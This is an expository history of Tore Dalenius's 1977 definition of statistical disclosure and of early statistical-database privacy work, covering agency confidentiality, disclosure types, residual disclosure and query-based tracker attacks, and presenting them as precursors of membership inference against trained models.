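# Dalenius's 1977 definition of disclosure and early statistical-database privacy as precursors of membership inference

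## Statistical agencies, computers and the promise of confidentiality

Statistical disclosure is the leak of information about one person through statistics about a group. In 1977 the Swedish survey statistician Tore Dalenius defined it broadly as occurring when a release of statistics lets someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without the release. He had government tables in mind. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning models cite him because a model, like a table, is built from many people's records, and publishing it may reveal information about any one of them.

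A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the program's outputs fit a set of example records, such as patients' charts with their diagnoses. The model can then make predictions about new cases. It need not contain any chart in readable form, but every chart had some influence on the parameters.

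Membership inference is the attempt to determine, from a trained model or other published result, whether a particular record was in the data used to produce it. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

A statistical release is anything computed from many people's records and made available, such as a table, an average, a file without names or a trained model. Official statisticians worried about the first three for decades before anyone worried about trained models.

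### What an agency releases

An agency such as the US Census Bureau or Statistics Sweden collects facts about individual people, households and firms in order to publish facts about groups. Its most familiar product is the table of counts. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), a US government study to which Dalenius contributed, contains this example, which counts the people drawing benefits in three counties by age:

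| Age | County A | County B | County C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 65–69 | 15 | 60 | 4 |
| 70–74 | 11 | 34 | 0 |
| 75 and over | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| All ages | 37 | 121 | 4 |

The table contains no names, but all four beneficiaries in County C are between 65 and 69, so a reader who knows that a neighbour there draws benefits learns the neighbour's age to within five years.

Tables of amounts give the total or average of some quantity, such as sales or wages, for each category. Small categories are an even bigger problem in these tables. In another of the committee's examples, one industry has 18 establishments with total sales of $450 million and a second has a single establishment with sales of $125 million. The second total therefore reveals that firm's sales to its customers and rivals.

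Agencies also release microdata, which are files with one record per person, household or firm, from which the agency has removed names, addresses and other direct identifiers. Researchers like them because they can make tables the agency never thought of. The Census Bureau released its first public file of this kind in 1963, with records from the 1960 census for one household in a thousand and very little geographic detail. By the 1970s the Internal Revenue Service was selling a sample of individual tax returns with 150 items from each. The details left in a record can still identify someone, since ten characteristics with four categories each allow more than a million combinations. Some households are unusual enough to be recognized from only a few characteristics, and the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gave the example of a 66-year-old judge married to a 23-year-old actress.

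A census covers every member of a population, while a sample survey collects data from a selected part and uses the results to estimate figures for the whole. Everyone knows that a resident's record is in a census, or should be, but an outsider usually cannot tell whether a given person was in a survey. Sample membership is the fact that a person's record is in the data behind a release.

Files varied widely in the share of the population they included. For the Census Bureau's annual file from its Current Population Survey, the committee put the chance of finding a particular person at about 1 in 1,400. A file of birth records from the National Center for Health Statistics held half of all US births and, for some states in 1972 and 1973, all of them. The public files from the 1970 census were six samples, each containing a different one percent of the population.

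### Why agencies promise confidentiality

A statistical agency depends on people answering its questions truthfully. Kraus (2013), in *Statistical Dèjá Vu*, a history of an American dispute over government data, quotes a 1957 letter in which Robert Burgess, then director of the Census Bureau, explained the Bureau's confidentiality policy. The Bureau wanted to help researchers and would make extra tables for them, but it kept individual replies confidential to protect respondents' rights and because looser rules might lower the quality of the statistics. Burgess wrote that researchers would then lose more than anyone, and that many of them had urged the Bureau not to loosen the rules.

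Under Title 13 of the US Code, the Census Bureau may not issue a publication from which a reader can identify the data that a particular person or firm supplied. Other agencies worked under similarly absolute statutes. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology observed that a literal reading would stop or drastically reduce the flow of federal statistics, because almost any table reveals something, at least approximately, about everyone known to be in it. In practice, agencies tried to keep the chance of disclosure very low. Officials had to judge how low it should be, with little guidance from the statutes on whether to release a given table.

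### What computers changed

Tabulation had taken a great deal of clerical labour, which limited how many tables an agency could produce. Electronic computers removed much of that limit, and agencies began to make tables to order. In April 1959 the Bureau of the Budget, which coordinated federal statistics, stated that agencies should meet outside researchers' requests as fully as possible through special tabulations. Kraus reports that in 1965 a committee of social scientists found more than 600 major data sets in 20 federal agencies, on some 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes.

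Every special table came from the same records as the published volumes, so releases began to overlap. A table that is harmless alone may reveal something when compared with another, and an agency had to check each new table against everything it had already released. Researchers sometimes asked the Census Bureau for its annual Current Population Survey file with a different set of geographical areas, and offered to give up half or more of the other items in exchange. The Bureau refused because anyone could have matched the new file to the old one record by record and placed people in the smaller areas where the two sets of boundaries overlapped.

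An agency official could inspect a table before it was printed, but not the thousands of tables that buyers of a public tape might make, or the other lists they might compare it with. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology took some comfort from the expense of matching records by computer, though that expense was bound to fall.

*Computers and Privacy*, a 1969 survey by the computer scientist Lance Hoffman, described many systems in which users at separate terminals shared one computer. Most of these systems protected information with passwords, and a password typically opened a whole file. Hoffman noted that few people had studied how to let a user see only part of a file.

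One answer is to let users ask only for statistics. Such a database returns the number of people who meet some description, or their average income, but does not show any single record. Passwords don't stop authorised users from deducing information about individuals from the answers, and a user at a terminal can choose a second question after seeing the reply to the first.

### Data banks as a political issue

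The American public learned of the idea of a databank used only for statistics through a proposal for a National Data Center. In April 1965 a Social Science Research Council committee, led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles, recommended a single centre to preserve federal data and serve researchers inside and outside government. Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the Bureau of the Budget, backed the plan that December, and a task force under Carl Kaysen also backed it in October 1966.

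According to Kraus, supporters of the planned centre could not explain at hearings in the House of Representatives in July 1966 how it would differ from a system for compiling dossiers on citizens. A New Jersey newspaper ran the headline "A Giant Peeping Tom", and *The New York Times* wrote of an Orwellian nightmare. Cornelius Gallagher, the congressman who chaired the hearings, accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers but worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" as the years went by. In August 1968 his subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until experts had fully explored the technical means of protecting privacy, and the government never built it.

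Meldman (1969), in *Centralized Information Systems and the Legal Right to Privacy*, tried to distinguish intelligence systems, which return a named citizen's file, from statistical centres, which answer questions about groups. The debate had conflated the two. A statistical centre also has to store identities, because researchers want to link one person's records from several agencies. Gallagher's subcommittee concluded that this made it just as dangerous as an intelligence system. Meldman thought the centre could keep the identities locked away without hampering research at all.

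Both sides argued mainly about who might get access to the stored records. The possibility that the statistics alone could reveal information about a person seems to have received much less attention, although a technical appendix to Dunn's report did propose that staff audit results for confidentiality before giving them to customers. The appendix warned that this raised "complex and difficult issues", and expressed confidence that mathematics and computer science would settle them.

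The wider worry about records outlasted the data centre. Elliot Richardson, the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, appointed a Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems, which began meeting in the spring of 1972. Most of its members felt no great urgency at first, but testimony from more than 100 witnesses changed their minds. Their 1973 report was mostly about record-keeping but also touched on published statistics. The committee proposed that an agency taking "reasonable precautions" against statistical disclosure would have met its duty not to release data traceable to individuals.

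Congress passed the Privacy Act the following year. The Act does not address disclosure through tables, but it lets an agency release records for statistical research without their subjects' consent if the recipient promises in writing to use them for nothing else and the records are "not individually identifiable". In its 1975 guidelines, the Office of Management and Budget interpreted this phrase strictly to mean that nobody should reasonably be able to deduce an identity, even by combining several statistical records or consulting public sources. An agency that met this test might then have to give the same file to anyone who requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

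*When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) describes how the return of Sweden's census forms in October 1970 set off intense controversy in the press, even though the questions differed little from those of 1960 and 1965. Critics feared that the authorities would use personal code numbers to link computer files. They also objected to Statistics Sweden's sale of personal data, which the country's tradition of open public records allowed. The parliamentary ombudsman had to rule on 23 complaints.

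The public may have been calmer than the newspapers. In a survey that Statistics Sweden ran late that autumn, 71 percent of respondents thought the census useful and only 13 percent had felt uneasy about some of the questions, but 35 percent saw a risk that the data would leak. The survey may have understated public concern, because its respondents had agreed to answer another questionnaire from the same agency.

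A Swedish government committee that had been working since 1969 proposed a data law in June 1972, and parliament adopted it on 12 April 1973. *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019), a legal history, dates the finished Data Act to 11 May 1973. It also covers an older law from the German state of Hesse, but Sweden's was the first for a whole country. Anyone who wanted to keep a computer register of personal data now needed permission from a new Data Inspection Board.

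### Tore Dalenius

Dalenius (1917–2002) had helped to build Statistics Sweden, the agency at the centre of the Swedish quarrel, and had set up its Survey Research Centre. He came from Jukkasjärvi in the far north of the country and wrote his doctoral thesis on sampling in Sweden. He became a professor at Stockholm University, moved permanently to the United States in the early 1970s and ended his career as a visiting professor at Brown University. He first became known for his work on how to divide a population into groups before sampling from each, including where to draw the boundaries.

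In their 2002 obituary of Dalenius in *The Survey Statistician*, the journal of the International Association of Survey Statisticians, Lars Lyberg and Anders Christianson describe the protection of respondents as his second major research project at Stockholm. Survey designers usually aimed for the smallest error at a given cost. Dalenius added the condition "with maintained integrity for those who provide the data". The wording sounds odd in English because Swedish speakers use "personal integrity" for what Americans call privacy. Lyberg and Christianson do not connect this interest to the census dispute, though the timing suggests a possible connection.

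*Data Swapping*, Fienberg and McIntyre's 2005 review of a protection method that Dalenius devised with Steven Reiss, also dates his concern with confidentiality to the 1970s. The two statisticians add that most ways of preventing disclosure at that time had essentially no formal statistical content. Agencies had rules of thumb, such as a minimum number of people per table, but no agreed account of what the rules were meant to prevent.

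In early 1976 the US government formed the group of officials that would write the 1978 report, with Dalenius as a consultant. The group searched statutes, regulations and journals and also found no widely accepted definition of disclosure. Dalenius worked one out while advising the group, which printed it almost word for word in its report.

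## Dalenius's definition of disclosure

The US officials whom Dalenius advised began by reading the statutes. The ban in Title 13 applied to the Census Bureau, and a 1976 amendment to the tax code barred the Internal Revenue Service from publishing statistics that anyone could associate, "directly or indirectly", with a particular taxpayer. The National Center for Health Statistics could not publish information if the person who supplied it, or whom it described, was identifiable and had not consented. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology concluded that the statutes all banned publishing information that a reader could connect to a particular person or firm.

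Dalenius thought such bans too vague to apply. He started from Webster's dictionary, which defines disclosure as opening something up to view or knowledge, and noted that Title 13 had narrowed this idea by adding identification. The narrower idea still gave officials no clear procedure. For instance, Title 13 does not settle whether a reader who works out a neighbour's approximate age from the County C row of the benefit table has identified data that a respondent supplied.

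### Earlier attempts at a definition

Ivan Fellegi of Statistics Canada had proposed a more precise idea in 1972, which he called inadvertent direct disclosure. It occurs when a reader recognizes a respondent from that person's characteristics and also learns something new about them. Many looser definitions required only recognition.

Fellegi and Phillips (1974), in *Statistical Confidentiality*, used a census table to explain the difference between recognizing a person and learning something about him. The table counts the workers of one municipality by industry and occupation, and the cell for statisticians in the synthetic textile industry contains a 1. A reader may realize that this must be Joe Smith, but only by already knowing that he is a statistician in a synthetic textile mill. The table contains nothing else about him, so the reader learns nothing new. If the agency also breaks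 the table down by age, the lone statistician appears in the column for ages 30 to 39, and the reader learns his age group.

This reasoning leads to a test that a computer can apply. A 1 in a cell is harmless as long as none of the corresponding totals is also 1. If one of them is, some of the characteristics are enough to identify the person, and the table reveals the remaining one. An agency might set the critical total at two or three instead, because if the mill employed two statisticians, each could read the other's age from the table.

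A table of amounts can disclose personal information with fewer breakdowns than a table of counts needs. If the table gave total income instead of the number of workers, the cell for textile statisticians would reveal Joe Smith's income without any breakdown by age. Even a cell with several people may be unsafe, because one income may be far larger than the rest. Fellegi and Phillips suggested limiting the share of a total that could come from any single response.

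Fellegi and Phillips also described negative disclosure, which comes from an empty cell. If a table shows that nobody in an area earns more than $40,000, a reader who knows that someone lives there learns that this person earns $40,000 or less, without having to recognize them from a count of 1. Fellegi and Phillips doubted that anyone could prosecute an agency for this, but they considered it a disclosure. For the 1971 census, Statistics Canada dealt with it by randomly rounding counts up or down to a multiple of five, so that a published zero could stand for any number from 0 to 4.

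In a 1971 chapter for the President's Commission on Federal Statistics, Morris Hansen distinguished exact disclosure from approximate disclosure, in which a reader learns only that someone's value lies within a range. He suggested that sufficiently wide classes could avoid approximate disclosure as well, for example if each class's upper limit was at least double its lower limit, as in an income class of $10,000 to $20,000. Fellegi had not said whether learning a range or a probability counted as disclosure under his definition. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology found all of these attempts to define disclosure useful, but none broad enough to cover the problems agencies met in practice.

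### The parts of Dalenius's framework

Dalenius defined disclosure in terms of four components: the population a survey can reach, the data about its members, the statistics the agency releases, and any other data that might exist. He used "survey" to include a census. The committee extended the definition to statistics compiled from administrative records, such as benefit files.

Dalenius began with a set of identifiable objects, such as people or firms, which he called the total population, T. A survey usually reaches only part of T, because the agency finds respondents through a list or some other means, which statisticians call a frame. F is the part of T that the frame covers. In his example, T is all Swedish citizens and F is those living in Sweden, so a Swedish citizen living in Chicago belongs to T but not to F. A sample survey divides F into the people selected and those left out.

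The data about each member of F can serve three functions. Identifying data, such as a registration number or a name and address, single the person out. Classifying data, such as sex and age, assign the person to one of the groups for which the agency will publish figures. The remaining data, which Dalenius wrote as characteristics X, Y, ..., Z, are the information the survey exists to collect. The same item can serve more than one function. Age, for example, may be a heading in a table of wages and also a characteristic the survey sets out to measure.

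The agency produces the released statistics S from these data. Dalenius distinguished macrostatistics, which are counts, averages and other figures for sets of people, from microstatistics, which are individual records without the identifiers. Other writers call microstatistics microdata, and Dalenius illustrated them with an excerpt from a Census Bureau public file.

The remaining component is E, the extra-objective data, which was Dalenius's term for any data that the survey was not designed to collect. Later writers usually call it auxiliary information, meaning whatever a reader or an attacker knows from elsewhere. Examples include a trade directory and a neighbour's memory.

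Dalenius considered one member of T, here called K, and a characteristic D. D can be a yes-or-no property, with the value 1 if K has it and 0 otherwise, or an amount, such as an income. In the version of the definition the committee printed, a disclosure has taken place if the release of S "makes it possible to determine the value" of D for K "more accurately than is possible without access to S". Dalenius called this a D-disclosure. If D was one of the surveyed characteristics, the disclosure might be an X-disclosure or a Y-disclosure.

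The committee had changed a few of Dalenius's terms. The statisticians Duncan and Lambert, in *Disclosure-Limited Data Dissemination* (1986), quote the same sentence with "the microdata value" in place of D. That wording suggests an entry in somebody's record, while the committee's version leaves open what D is. Both versions compare what a reader can determine with the statistics to what the reader could determine without them.

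### How much the wording covers

Dalenius stated that K could belong to F or to the rest of T, so K need not have taken part in the survey or even have been within its reach. Suppose a survey of Swedish citizens living in Sweden shows that nearly all retired sea captains draw pensions of about the same size. A reader can then make a better guess at the pension of a Swedish captain who has retired to Spain and did not take part in the survey. By Dalenius's definition, this is a disclosure about that captain.

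Population inference means learning about a person from a general pattern, and it works equally well whether or not the agency used that person's record. Dalenius's definition counts both population inference and leaks from a person's own record as disclosure, without distinguishing between them. Research on membership inference depends on that distinction.

D can also be something the survey never measured. Dalenius allowed it to be X, Y or Z but added that "it may be some other characteristic". A table of cigarette purchases might improve a reader's estimate of someone's risk of lung disease even if the survey included no health questions. Sample membership also qualifies, because it is a property K either has or lacks, though the text the committee printed does not mention this case.

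Dalenius set no minimum for the gain in accuracy. In one of the committee's examples, four beneficiaries in a state receive an average of $158 a month, so none of them can receive more than the total of $632. A reader who had no idea how large such payments were has gained a little accuracy, and that is enough for disclosure. The definition requires only that the release make the calculation possible, so disclosure can occur even if nobody makes the calculation, recognizes a beneficiary, or is harmed.

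Dalenius also did not define "accurately", and the sentence that defines disclosure does not mention E. Auxiliary information still matters, because what a reader can determine without S depends on what the reader already knows. The table that gives Joe Smith's age group discloses nothing to a colleague who learned his age at his last birthday party.

### The definition applied to tables

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology used small invented tables to work out the forms that disclosure can take. Two of them count the beneficiaries in two counties by race, and differ only in the figures for County B:

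| | White | Black | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 15 | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| County B, first table | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| County B, second table | 0 | 28 | 2 | 30 |

In the first table all 30 beneficiaries in County B are black, so anyone who knows that a person draws benefits there can be certain the person is black. The committee called this exact disclosure. It used the term only for cells that are as narrow as the underlying records allow. A single race qualifies, but the age group of 65 to 69 in County C does not, because the records contain single years of age.

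From the second table, a reader can still tell that no beneficiary in County B is white, which is an approximate disclosure. The reader can also assign a probability of 0.93 (28 in 30) that any given beneficiary there is black, which the committee called a probability-based disclosure. This makes the reader's estimate more accurate for 28 people. For the other two, the reader correctly learns that they are not white but becomes more confident in the wrong belief that they are black.

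Agencies could control probability-based disclosure by setting a minimum and a maximum for a cell's share of its total. An agency with limits of 10 and 90 percent, for example, would withhold the second table as well as the first. The committee let each agency choose its own limits and noted that many might see no need to prevent such inferences. Those agencies could set the limits at 0 and 100 percent.

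Statistics about large groups can still disclose information about individuals. In another example, 36 beneficiaries receive an average of $190 a month. If the law sets the maximum payment at $190, all 36 must receive exactly that amount. If the maximum is $192, each must receive at least $120, because the other 35 could account for at most $6,720 of the $6,840 paid out. Both conclusions depend on knowing the legal maximum as well as the average. The maximum is extra-objective data in Dalenius's sense, and anyone could look it up.

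Readers can use knowledge of firms in the same way. Suppose five establishments in an industry have total sales of $125 million. If another source shows that they have about the same number of employees, a reader can estimate sales of $25 million for each. If it shows instead that one employs 80 percent of the industry's workers, a reader can reasonably estimate that establishment's sales at $100 million.

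The committee called disclosure indirect if a reader has to combine several tables. For example, one table might give sales of $200 million for the five companies in an industry, and another $150 million for the four companies in one of its two branches. Subtraction shows that the only company in the other branch had sales of $50 million. Fellegi called disclosure that arises only from combining releases "residual disclosure", and he had already proved when it can occur. Counts can be combined too. If one table shows 1,402 men aged 75 and over with medical coverage, and another shows 1,402 with both medical and hospital coverage, then every man of that age with medical coverage also has hospital coverage.

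All these readers are outsiders, but members of a group can combine the published data with what they know about themselves. The committee called the result internal disclosure. If an industry in one county has 94 workers, of whom 93 are white and one is black, the black worker learns that all the others are white. If two people receive an average benefit of $70, each can subtract their own payment from the $140 total to find the other's, although an outsider cannot determine either. Several members may also pool their information, and the committee advised agencies to decide how large a coalition they wanted to guard against.

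A company included in a published total may even learn about its competitors from the rule that an agency uses to protect its tables. Agencies commonly used dominance rules, which require them to withhold a total if one or two firms account for more than a fixed percentage of it. Suppose an agency publishes total sales of $1,000,000 for six companies, one of which knows that it sold $750,000 itself. If that company does not know the rule, it can conclude only that no competitor sold more than $250,000. If it knows that the agency withholds totals in which two firms have more than 90 percent, it can conclude that no competitor sold more than $150,000, because the agency would otherwise have withheld the total. If the threshold is 80 percent, no competitor can have sold more than $50,000, and since the five competitors sold $250,000 in all, each must have sold exactly $50,000. The Census Bureau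 kept its thresholds secret for this reason.

These cases are the best argument for a broad definition. A test that flagged only totals of one, two or three, as Fellegi and Phillips proposed for counts, would have passed both versions of County B and the 36 beneficiaries. Their limit on any one firm's share, if the agency had set it at 80 percent, would have passed the total for six companies.

### Control instead of elimination

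By Dalenius's definition, nearly every useful table discloses something about somebody. Just before printing the definition, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology therefore warned against requiring zero risk, for the same reason it objected to reading the statutes literally. In its findings, it added that neither Dalenius nor the committee meant to imply that disclosure in this sense should never happen. The definition was meant to help officials find all the potential disclosures in a proposed release, so that they could decide which were unacceptable and prevent those.

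In a 1977 passage quoted by Duncan and Lambert, Dalenius wrote that it was "clearly not satisfactory to aim at maximum protection of individual privacy", because achieving it would deprive people of statistical programmes that could improve their living conditions. He wanted a reasoned balance between the individual's right to protection and society's need to know. In 1974 he had written that producers of statistics had to steer between publishing too much and too little. He expected them to make both kinds of mistake, and to draw more and louder criticism when they published too much.

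In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor later attributed to Dalenius the goal that nothing about an individual should be learnable from a database "that cannot be learned without access to the database", and proved that no useful database can meet a natural formalization of it. This goal, now known as the Dalenius desideratum, uses the same comparison as his definition but requires that disclosure never occur, which Dalenius did not require.

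The committee compared an agency to a statistician testing a hypothesis, who can make two kinds of error. An agency can release information that embarrasses or harms a person, or withhold information that would have benefited society, and any policy that nearly eliminates one error is likely to increase the other. For example, the Census Bureau surveyed students about financial aid for the National Center for Education Statistics, but refused to give it the names of the students' colleges in case the names helped identify the students. The Center then could not analyse, as it had planned, how financial aid varied with the type of institution.

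Dalenius also helped to write the committee's chapter on tables, which explains how to evaluate a proposed table. Officials should first judge the disclosure risk, then decide whether it is acceptable. The risk rises with the detail in the table, especially for small areas, and with the amount of outside information about the same people. It falls if the data contain errors or come from a small sample. The committee considered a risk too high if it might cause more than negligible harm to a person or damage the agency's ability to collect data in future. A risk could also be too low, if the agency was withholding useful information unnecessarily.

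The acceptable risk of disclosure depends partly on the subject of the data. Facts about health, money or sexual behaviour are more sensitive than facts already in public records, and many facts become less sensitive as they age. The acceptable risk also depends on the likely consequences. It must be very small if a table might reveal that someone had received treatment for a venereal disease or a drinking problem. An agency also has to keep any promise it made to its respondents. If it made none and the information is harmless, disclosure is much less of a concern.

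The committee looked for evidence that statistical disclosure had hurt anyone. It published an appeal for cases in January 1977, asked the federal Privacy Protection Study Commission and questioned colleagues. The only complaints it found came from people who blamed census summaries by zip code for an increase in their junk mail. The search was fairly thorough but could easily have missed harm, because people seldom know when a colleague has worked out their salary from a table.

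Some large corporations challenged in court the Federal Trade Commission's plan to publish financial totals for any line of business in which at least four companies reported. They argued that rivals could combine the totals with other information to estimate an individual company's figures, and they presented a method for doing so. The Commission acknowledged that rivals could work out a range for a company's figures, but replied that it had promised only to publish nothing from which they could calculate exact values. In Hansen's terms, it had promised to prevent exact disclosure but not approximate disclosure.

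The committee did not always apply the broad definition it had adopted. In 1967 an article by Phil Hirsch had accused the Census Bureau of breaking its promise of confidentiality by releasing the distribution of incomes in six groups of Illinois doctors, such as surgeons in the Chicago area. The committee answered that the release provided no information about particular doctors. Under the broad definition this was very probably wrong, because anyone who knew a Chicago surgeon could now better estimate that surgeon's income. The committee could have replied that this disclosure was acceptable, but it denied that any had occurred, and so returned to the older idea that disclosure requires someone to identify an individual's data.

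### Measuring and sorting disclosures

Dalenius's 1977 definition includes no measure of how much a release discloses. George Duncan and Diane Lambert provided one in their 1986 article. They observed that readers combine a release with what they already know, and almost any release gives them some new information. An agency therefore cannot avoid disclosure entirely, but it can try to keep the amount below an acceptable level.

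Duncan and Lambert represent a reader's beliefs about a person as a set of probabilities, which the reader revises after seeing the release. An uncertainty function assigns each set of probabilities a number, which is higher when the reader knows less. The reader's knowledge gain is the uncertainty before the release minus the uncertainty after it.

One of their examples uses 224 estate tax returns filed in 1983, all for estates of $10 million or more. Of these, 163 were worth under $20 million, 31 were worth between $20 million and $30 million, and 30 were larger. A reader knows that an invented person, Veronica Berry Rich, is among the 224, but has no other reason to place her in one group rather than another. After seeing the table, the reader should assign probabilities of 0.728, 0.138 and 0.134 to her being in each group, from smallest estates to largest. If the reader also knows that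 her home was in the Northeast, the figures for that region change the probabilities to 0.732, 0.179 and 0.089.

A simple measure of uncertainty is the chance that the reader's best guess is wrong. A reader who at first thought the three groups equally likely had a 67 percent chance of error. The national figures reduce this to about 27 percent, and knowing her region barely changes it further.

An agency could refuse to publish if the reader's remaining uncertainty would be too low or the knowledge gain too large. Duncan and Lambert showed that some existing policies amount to rules of this type, including one the committee had described in 1978, which keeps every cell's share of its total away from 0 and 100 percent. Unlike Dalenius's wording, their measure allows for a negative knowledge gain, because a surprising table may leave a reader less certain than before.

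Duncan and Lambert accepted that it is hard in general to decide what the reader believed beforehand. They suggested that historical data might supply plausible starting beliefs, and that an agency might not need to know them precisely if it only wanted to keep disclosure within a limit.

Meanwhile, writers on microdata had begun to use "disclosure" for several different events, which Duncan and Lambert distinguished in *The Risk of Disclosure for Microdata* (1989). Identity disclosure occurs when a reader links a released record to a particular person. Attribute disclosure occurs when that link lets the reader learn something reliable about the person. Inferential disclosure, their term for Dalenius's concept, occurs when a reader infers something new about a person, even if the information is inexact and the reader has linked no record to that person. Joe Smith suffers identity disclosure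 when the reader finds him in the table and attribute disclosure when the reader sees his age group. The probability of 0.93 in County B is an inferential disclosure.

Duncan and Lambert used data swapping to illustrate the need for the inferential category. In this protection method, developed by Dalenius and Steven Reiss, an agency exchanges values between records before release. Linking a name to a swapped record means little, because its values come from several people, but a firm could still learn a competitor's sensitive figure from the file.

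Duncan and Lambert also reported a fourth type, which they called population or model disclosure. In this type, proposed by Palley and Simonoff in 1986, the confidential information is a relationship, not a fact about any one person. For example, an employer might want to conceal how salaries depend on employees' characteristics, and the Internal Revenue Service withheld its model of tax compliance from the public.

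An agency's choice among these meanings of disclosure affects whom it tries to protect. Statisticians who worried about identity disclosure focused most on outliers, people with unusual values, because they are the easiest to find in a file. Palley and Simonoff considered data without outliers more dangerous, because outliers can distort a statistical model. Without them, a reader can fit a good model and use it to predict the sensitive characteristics of typical people.

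European statistical offices now concentrate on identity and attribute disclosure. In *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025) say disclosure occurs when released data let anyone recognize a person or organisation, or learn something new about them. This is nearly as broad as Dalenius's definition, but the handbook names only identity and attribute disclosure as types of disclosure risk and covers inferential disclosure only in its glossary. The glossary gives the example of a file showing a high correlation between income and the price of a home. As house prices are usually public, a third party could use the correlation to infer a particular owner's income.

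Hundepool and colleagues give two reasons why statistical institutes are generally not concerned about inferential disclosure. First, a major purpose of statistics is to let users discover relationships between variables, so an institute that treated every inference as a disclosure could release nothing. Second, inferences describe how groups behave and often predict individual values poorly.

The 1978 committee had already used the first argument to justify tolerating some disclosures, but it still counted them as disclosures. Many correlations do predict poorly for individuals, but in a county where 28 of 30 beneficiaries are black, a guess that a particular beneficiary is black will usually be right. The handbook's glossary has a separate entry for probability-based disclosures, worded almost as the committee worded it, which covers statements that the data make very likely but not certain.

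## Combining permitted answers to single out one person

Dalenius's definition of disclosure covers even a small improvement in a reader's guess about someone. Much of the technical research of the 1970s concerned a more serious leak called residual disclosure, in which a reader combines individually harmless releases to work out an exact fact about one person. Computer scientists met the same problem in databases that answer queries on demand and called it compromise. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) defines a compromise as occurring when a questioner deduces new confidential information from the answers to one or more queries. It is positive if he learns a value, such as a salary, and negative if he only rules a value out.

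### Fellegi's condition for residual disclosure

The simplest residual disclosures take one subtraction, as with the company that was alone in its branch of an industry. Others are harder to notice. Suppose a shop with five employees publishes four wage totals, one for each of its two shifts and two departments. Anna and Bo work the day shift, and Carl and Dora work the night shift. Anna and Carl work in sales, and Bo and Dora work in the stockroom. Emil, the manager, belongs to neither shift, but the shop includes his wage in both department totals. In this table, a 1 means that the total includes the person's wage.

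| Published total | Anna | Bo | Carl | Dora | Emil | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $80,000 |
| Night shift | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Sales | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $140,000 |
| Stockroom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $140,000 |

Every total covers at least two people, and subtracting one total from another never isolates anyone. But the two department totals add up to $280,000 and count Emil twice and everyone else once. The two shift totals add up to $140,000 and count everyone else once but leave Emil out. The difference, $140,000, is twice Emil's wage, so he earns $70,000.

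The other wages remain uncertain. Anna, Bo, Carl and Dora could earn $30,000, $50,000, $40,000 and $20,000, but the totals would be the same if they earned $35,000, $45,000, $35,000 and $25,000.

The ones and zeros form a matrix with four rows and rank 4. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row can be produced by adding and subtracting multiples of the others. Removing Emil's column lowers the rank to 3, because the sales row then equals the day row plus the night row minus the stockroom row. Removing only Anna's column leaves the rank at 4. In general, a set of totals determines a person's value exactly when removing that person's column lowers the rank. In 1972 Fellegi proved a necessary and sufficient condition for residual disclosure in terms of the rank of a matrix built from the published cells.

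The names and wages here are invented, but the pattern of the four totals comes from Dorothy Denning. Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, repeat her caution that a questioner can solve such equations only if he knows exactly which people each total covers. They thought few real users would know this.

Applying the condition to a real census takes a great deal of computing, because the matrix grows with every cell the agency publishes. Fellegi and Phillips pointed out that any test that catches every residual disclosure without false alarms is logically equivalent to this one, so a cleverer test could not avoid the difficulty. They thought testing was feasible for a modest publication plan, fixed in advance, in which few cells overlap. But Statistics Canada had built a program for its 1971 census that could make tables with up to ten dimensions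 for any area a customer outlined on a map, and it was impossible to test all of these.

### A dossier built from counts

In an online database, the user rather than the agency chooses the totals, and may be able to combine them to single out one person. Denning and Schlörer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, trace computer scientists' work on this problem to a 1970 article by Lance Hoffman and W. F. Miller, "Getting a Personal Dossier from a Statistical Data Bank". Hoffman and Miller's method requires only counts.

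Adam and Wortmann illustrate this kind of attack with a hospital database. The questioner knows that a patient, Mr X, is 42 and works for the ABC company, and asks how many patients are 42-year-old men employed by ABC. If the answer is 1, that patient is Mr X. The questioner then asks how many 42-year-old men employed by ABC have a diagnosis of schizophrenia. The answer is 1 if Mr X has this diagnosis and 0 if he does not. By repeating the query with a different characteristic each time, the questioner can learn everything the database holds about Mr X.

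The obvious remedy is to refuse questions about groups of fewer than *k* people. The system must also refuse questions about groups that include nearly everybody, because a questioner could otherwise ask about everyone except Mr X and subtract the answer from the total. In a database of *n* records, the system therefore answers only questions about groups of between *k* and *n* − *k* people.

In 1975 Jan Schlörer, of the University of Ulm, showed how to get around this rule. Denning and colleagues explain his method with an invented database of twelve university employees, in which the system answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. The questioner knows that Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science, so the system would refuse a question about that group. He instead asks for the number and total salary of all the women, and then of the women who are not professors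 of computer science. The five women earn $90,000 in total and the four other than Dodd earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000.

Schlörer's method used counts, so the questioner had to guess one possible salary after another until a count confirmed it. J. Palme had shown in 1974 that totals reveal the salary without guessing. Both methods require a description that matches only the target. Schlörer drew 100 records at random from a medical database and found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of them. Someone who knows ten characteristics of a patient can split those characteristics into two parts in at most 1,024 ways, and needs only one split that produces groups of a permitted size.

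### The general tracker

A tracker is a set of permitted queries that together yield the answer to a forbidden one. Schlörer's method requires a new tracker for each target. Denning and colleagues found a general tracker, which lets an attacker target any record in the database with queries about the same group of people.

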